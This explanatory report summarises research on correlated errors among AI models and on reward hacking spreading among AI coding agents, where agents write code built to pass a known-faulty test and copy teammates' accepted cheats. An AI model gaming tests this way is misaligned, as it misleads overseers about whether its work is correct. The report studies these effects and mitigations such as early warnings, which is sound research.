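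Some measurements suggest shared errors and shared ideas. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared models' judgements about emotional norms with people's. The average correlation was 0.72 between models but only 0.47 between models and people, which suggests that the models often differed from people in the same direction. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT users each produced more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike because the model gave different people similar ones.

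Using several models can help only if their errors differ. Suppose three reviewers each make a mistake 10% of the time. Their majority verdict is wrong 2.8% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they always err together. Agreement between copies of the same model is therefore weak evidence of correctness, as in the training run where every sample gave the answer 0.

On ModeBench, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that two models together covered more solutions than either alone, because they had settled on different answers. Jiang and colleagues found that different models' answers overlap on open-ended prompts, which suggests a smaller benefit there. Before relying on one model to check another, a developer can measure how often both fail on the same cases.

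### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model can also behave differently when it sees what other copies have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on AI coding agents, mostly using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each problem had a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but many broke the rules by writing code designed to pass that test.

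Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some of the first cheats happened without an example to copy. A sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat.

Testing agents separately can badly underestimate the risk to a team. If each of 16 agents independently has a 7% chance of cheating, there is a 69% chance that at least one will. If an automatic check accepts that cheat, the other agents then have an example to follow.

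Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and no work was marked as accepted. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat in every round. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without. This comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the controlled team experiments, because agents in the same network worked on the same problem, and some problems may have encouraged cheating more than others.

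Rejecting cheats reduced copying but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. An approval may act as permission, but even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass the test.

Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, and 82% if the record marked it as accepted. In the large networks, warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, versus 30% without them. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before code is accepted. The experiments directly support early warnings, but they didn't test whether hidden tests reduce cheating.

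The evidence that agents copy cheats is strong for this task, but it may not apply to other models or other work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted. The cheating also didn't always persist, as all 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rules when they moved to a second problem.

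The models' weights never changed in these experiments, so the cheating did not spread through a training objective. Vaid leaves open what would happen if accepted cheats entered a later model's training data. Honest code fails the faulty test, so almost all the accepted solutions to such a problem would be cheats, even if agents rarely cheated. Training on accepted work would then teach the next model to cheat on those problems.
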